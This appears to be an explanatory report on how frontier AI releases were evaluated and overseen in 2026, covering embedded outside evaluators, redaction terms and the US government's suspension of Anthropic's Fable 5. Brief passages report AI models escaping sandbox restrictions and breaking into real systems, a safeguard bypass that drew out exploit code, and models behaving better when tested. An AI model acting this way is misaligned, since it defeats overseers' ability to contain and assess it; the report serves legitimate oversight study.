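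A separate approver is most useful when the decision depends on something outside the evaluator's expertise. One agency can sensibly weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, because both mostly affect the same patients and appear in the same trials. The Predator drone's value depended on a war that the testers were not running. A frontier model that helps both defenders and attackers in cybersecurity seems more like the drone. An evaluator can measure what the model does and how well its safeguards hold, but someone else may know better how badly the defenders need it.

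By this evidence, the FRONTIER Act is firmer on the less useful of the two separations, since developers would still hire their own evaluators. OpenAI's blueprint makes the more useful separation but lets developers approve their own models. The four industries let builders approve their own work mainly in routine cases. For example, Boeing can certify individual planes once the FAA has approved their design, and registered tradespeople in England can certify some of their own building work.

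An AI law could similarly let developers approve minor updates while an outside body decides on new models. The outside body would also have to decide which updates count as minor. Legally, the 737 MAX was an amendment to a design the FAA first approved in 1967.

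## What evaluators of AI companies have been able to see and publish

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employees test a new model and recommend what to do, and more senior people decide whether to release it. Outside evaluators saw much more of these companies in 2026 than before, but they could publish only what their agreements with the companies allowed.

### Sign-off inside the companies

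None of the three companies' safety frameworks gives the people who test a model a veto over its release. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive and could presumably refuse to agree, but the officer administers the policy and does not run the tests.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, test results go to a Safety Advisory Group of employees from across the company, which judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their appointee then decides, and can reject the recommendation. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework let the company release a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after a governance body inside Google had accepted the safety case, a structured argument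 that the risk is acceptable. The framework did not specify which body.

Internal evaluators can still be frank. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing team to review its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Anthropic, both accepted its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the evidence and arguments. METR saw an unredacted draft of the internal team's review, so the two judgements were not fully independent of each other.

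Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code for the review. Few outside evaluators have had that much access, but no outside evaluator has been less independent than Mythos 5, which was one of the main models that the assessment covered.

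Outside testing is largely up to the companies, apart from duties such as those in Illinois law and the EU's code. In their frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

### From finished models to the office

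Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model through a remote connection. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. They examined how long GPT-5 could work alone, whether it deceived its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work and cyberattacks. OpenAI treats these tests as a supplement to its own.

Tests of a model's final version come too late for some dangers. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no such test could have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this,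 so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the argument holds for any danger that arises while a company uses a model internally.

The first evaluators to work inside a developer had little time and a narrow task. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents at Anthropic, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

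For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the unedited text of the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public facts METR disclosed, but not whether it published the report.

Preparing for an outside evaluator can uncover problems before the evaluator has looked at anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems while it was supposed to be in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about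 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic had a strong reason to find the fourth case in July, since it was about to tell the public how many there were, but it found it only when it had to assemble a complete set of records for an outside evaluator.

### The terms of access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working inside the company, with nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company made this arrangement because it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, some of which would help criminals or competitors. METR sees the material and publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees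 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organizations. Each has its own subject:

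| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, systems and documents | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what its employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
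| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests of model behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. The nonprofit's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

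The most damaging term allows Transluce to publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, although it will be able to study at least one internal-only model. Much of the case for embedding evaluators was that dangers can appear before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the unredacted findings, but the public will not.

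A team of six from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Under a rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken remarks, but it could also keep important evidence from being published. At Boeing, a few employees knew some of the most important evidence about the 737 MAX, and it never reached the regulator. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo something similar and Apollo could not establish it some other way, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it, although Apollo could report that OpenAI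 had declined to do so.

OpenAI cannot require Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than assessment.

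Money is less of a problem in these arrangements than in Gujarat, where factories paid their own pollution auditors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest on-site assessment, only free use of its models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and desks. The consulting firm Accenture is an exception. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

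METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it depends on the companies for access rather than fees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors have a legal right to be there, so a bank can't remove them. The OpenAI pilots will expire. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

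### METR's review of the August risk report

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is the best public test so far of what an outside evaluator can say about a developer. The review covered the report's section on misalignment, where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July 2026.

Anthropic argued that its models probably could not do much serious harm without being noticed. It also argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, given how it had trained and tested the models, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Each claim, if sound, is a reason to think a catastrophe unlikely even if the others are wrong.

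In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

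METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and the difference matters for the next model because capability limits disappear as models improve. If the next model can do serious harm unnoticed, the case for releasing it will rest on the training and safeguards, the parts that METR found less convincing. A deployment authority that read only the verdict "low" would not know this.

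Reading the internal version of the report changed one of METR's judgements. That version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and after seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it, but the omission left the public with more reason than METR had to trust the monitoring.

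METR's access was poor in other respects. The October arrangement did not yet apply to Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its argument but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had missed.

Their formal independence was weak too. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a method but kept its conclusions. A company has good reason to allow criticism, because a veto would damage its reputation if people found out. But the public sees only the reviews that a company allowed, so readers can't tell from one published review how often companies would veto reviews with worse findings.

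### More access and more redaction

Two weeks later METR published the results of much deeper access. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI.

This time Anthropic could not veto the report, but it could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

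The lightweight October review was published in full, but the published version of the deeper November assessment omitted most of its best evidence. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one. An evaluator who sees internal data learns more secrets than one who sees only what the company has already written up, so the company will want to keep more out of the published report. Greater access therefore helps an evaluator reach a sound conclusion, but it may not help anyone else check it.

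The published estimates vary enough that checking them would be useful. METR's estimate of 1.9 came from an index of benchmark scores and had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Publishing the redacted evidence would have let other researchers try to settle the question, though it might not have been enough, since METR acknowledges that much of it was open to several interpretations.

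In November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee could question the company but, without the evidence, could hardly challenge its answers.

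METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the August report that would otherwise have stayed hidden. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what they said about Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97.

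METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the doubt where it mattered most. Readers know this only because an outsider saw both versions and could write about the difference.

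### How much access is enough

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the first level, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The top level would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

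By that measure, METR's October review is closer to the first level and its November assessment closer to the second. Neither could rule out that Anthropic had hidden something important. Several of the paper's many contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, that would gain work from such audits. This doesn't obviously bias their description of the levels.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. A company could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would have to tell the evaluator. Evaluators would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter and say whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. The most serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, if that failed, to a government body.

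That last step addresses a weakness that better access does not fix. In the earlier calculation, the chance of stopping a dangerous model depended on detecting the danger, reporting it honestly and acting on the report. Embedding an evaluator mainly improves detection. METR cannot stop a release, so the company or the government still decides whether to act on its findings.

Giving evaluators access also creates security risks. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its servers, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators who work on site can leave the most sensitive material at the company, which Charnock and colleagues list as an advantage of embedding evaluators.

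People who share an office for months tend to absorb each other's assumptions, so an evaluator working on site may stop noticing practices that would have seemed alarming in the first week. Gyges thinks METR was too close to Anthropic even before it began working on site. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. US bank regulators rotate their resident examiners, typically after about five years.

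METR's verdicts alone can't show whether it has been captured. In five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, METR accepted the company's overall conclusion about the level of risk. Suppose an independent reviewer would accept such conclusions nine times in ten, because the models were not yet very dangerous, and a captured reviewer would always accept them. Five acceptances in a row would then be only about 1.7 times as likely from a captured reviewer as from an independent one.

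METR's criticisms are better evidence of its independence. In its May review, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A reviewer who had come to share the company's perspective would probably have accepted that.

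Even an honest evaluator with full access would lack an agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing auditing and verification before anyone has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She also argues that standards cannot develop from judgements that only insiders can inspect. If she is right, heavy redaction prevents outsiders from checking an assessment and also deprives other researchers of the material they need to work out what a good assessment looks like. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave better than usual, which would limit what any evaluator can learn.

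### A small and voluntary record

All five reviews of company risk reports that METR has published since October 2025 concern Anthropic. Most of what the public knows about in-depth outside evaluation is therefore about one evaluator and one unusually willing company. OpenAI's programme is only weeks old, and Google has contributed to this record mainly by taking part in the four-company exercise.

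Every developer took part voluntarily. Companies that expect embarrassing results have the most reason to stay out, so the record may make outside evaluation look easier than it would be if it were legally required. The record also comes from a period when METR thought the risks were still low. A company that has to choose between a valuable release and a damaging report might use its rights to redact and refuse access much more freely.

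There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows what METR would have found with ordinary remote access during the same weeks, or what Anthropic's own staff would have found without METR. A developer could cheaply answer part of this question by giving the same model to two teams of similar skill, one inside the company and one outside, and publishing how many serious problems each found.

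## Government intervention in AI releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government stopped a release, which METR and the other outside evaluators could not do. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models three days after releasing them. Officials then delayed an OpenAI model, negotiated a voluntary review process and set up a task force. This is the first recorded case of a government acting as the deployment authority for frontier models, but important parts of the account rest on unnamed sources.

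### Voluntary tests and an order against licensing

Until then, the government had mostly tested models by agreement with developers and left release decisions to them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine traces CAISI's testing to the Biden administration and says it focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had run 40 evaluations by then, according to the newsletter SenX AI (2026).

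President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

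Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had refused to sign a similar draft over concerns about stifling innovation. That draft allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the three lead agencies had to consult. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the order gave the government's most experienced tester of frontier models only an advisory role.

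In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. The centres don't depend on developers for money, and their staff could work with classified material.

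### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

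At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

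Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Commerce often uses these letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

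In a document seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Anthropic's models, according to the Reuters story carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a 2018 export law and a power in it that Commerce had never used. Export specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. The executive order's refusal of licensing did not prevent him from using the export law, because it limited only what officials could do under that order.

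Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. The bypass would have worked just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. The order dealt with the problem only because Anthropic could not apply a nationality rule and so had to shut everyone out.

### Officials' reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, made the government's case on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating the public model from Mythos's full hacking abilities. Officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration then acted "reluctantly".

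This argument has some force. The safeguards were the public's only protection from a system that Anthropic itself had judged too dangerous for general release, and on 12 June nobody could be sure how far the bypass might extend.

Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed nothing new. It tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit code. It warned that recalling models over flaws this narrow would halt new releases across the industry. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, also thought the response was disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls.

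If Anthropic's tests were sound, removing Fable 5 did not keep this ability from anyone. The tests could not rule out a more serious bypass, though none was known. A pause of a few days to investigate would therefore have been easier to defend than 18 days of controls.

Several claims about who was at fault come only from unnamed sources:

- A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it.
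- An Anthropic source said officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. An administration official said the two sides had already talked for hours. Both accounts appear in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- Sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the evidence for this was unclear and that Anthropic said officials never raised it.
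- Sources told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that officials had warned the company its release would be the first test of the executive order.

The claim that the government approved the release matters most because, if it is true, the government reversed a judgement it had reached after its own testing within about a day, on the basis of one company's report. Anthropic says on the record that it worked with the government to test the safeguards before launch, but not that the government approved the release.

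### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often.

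The settlement covered much more than that repair. DW, citing another letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick's public explanation that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

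On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask which officials or outside evaluators had assessed the model, whether rival models had faced the same standard, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

The fullest public answers came from Jeffrey Kessler's testimony to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment belonged to CAISI. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary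 export licence applications, so the quicker procedure bypassed some of the government's technical experts.

Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did agree, it may have done so only after the order. Even if it agreed beforehand, Lutnick could reasonably have thought the safeguards were not strong enough for this model. But he published no threshold, so Congress could not tell whether he had overruled CAISI, applied a stricter standard or never asked for its view.

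Each party could point to someone else. Sacks blamed Amodei, Kessler referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, and Amazon declined to discuss its dealings with the government. A court might have established more about what happened. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but once the controls ended, a judge probably had little left to decide.

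### The delay to OpenAI's Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through a review before its general release. On 26 June, the company opened the model to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the launch at the government's request.

Quartz (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Sam Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval. The public release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

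The government cited no law that obliged OpenAI to wait. But the request came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had said such "soft mandates" were possible when Trump signed the executive order.

OpenAI made "significant changes" to Sol at the government's request, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal that does not specify the changes. The story adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic thought the government's measures were excessive for the problems officials had found. OpenAI had already argued that restricted access keeps useful tools from cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default. Altman was more conciliatory after the release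 and described a "collaborative back and forth".

The Sol review handled information better than the June order because CAISI could question OpenAI before the public had the model. It was only slightly better for accountability, because outsiders don't know what CAISI found or what OpenAI changed, and so can't judge whether the delay made anyone safer.

The two cases also bear on whether the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. The delay to Sol partly supports him, because it shows that officials were also worried about an OpenAI model. The support is limited because OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received an order.

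Altman also confirmed that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit from releases that needed its approval and from delays to OpenAI's competitors.

### From a voluntary framework to a task force

*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that officials negotiated with developers in July over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models. It also describes a three-way dispute over jurisdiction within the government before the executive order. By 29 July the framework for reviewing models was reportedly almost final, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) notes that it was still unclear how reviews would work, which models they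 would cover and whether the framework was truly voluntary. In October Liu still found no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Bessent separately responded to complaints about improvised decisions with a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA.

In September, Trump signed an Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of AI companies and called it "morally binding". In early October, he created the Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord with six frontier developers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

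On 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter that gave it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility".

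One of those leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. This could fill a gap, since in June the government acted on a flaw that another company had found. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

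### Who had the findings and who could act

| Body | Technical findings | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in Commerce | Tests of models before release, of Fable 5's safeguards and of Sol | None of its own |
| BIS, in Commerce | Leaves assessment to CAISI, according to Kessler | Export licensing |
| Secretary of Commerce | Unclear what he had seen by 12 June | Imposed and lifted the June controls |
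| NSA | Classified tests of hacking ability | Decides which models the voluntary review covers |
| Treasury and National Cyber Director | Helped to shape the voluntary framework | Took part in approving Sol, without citing a legal power |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incident reports, once the system exists | No new rules so far |

CAISI, the main evaluator, and BIS, the office with the legal power, both answer to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, so the system is less fragmented than the table suggests. Both were in the same department in June, and Congress still could not establish what had passed between them. Merging them would not obviously have helped. The department lacked a rule requiring the evaluator's written finding before the Secretary acted, or soon afterward in an emergency.

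The NSA is a harder problem because it is in another department and its tests are classified. The executive order has no rule for cases where the NSA considers a model dangerous and CAISI does not. The Super Intelligence Force could settle such disputes, but it could also become one more body that has to agree.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a process might not have restored Fable 5 sooner, because the FRONTIER Act allows more time to rule on a developer's challenge than the June controls lasted. But the bill would have required Lutnick to find an imminent catastrophic risk before acting. A bypass that exposed capabilities other public models already had might not have met that test.
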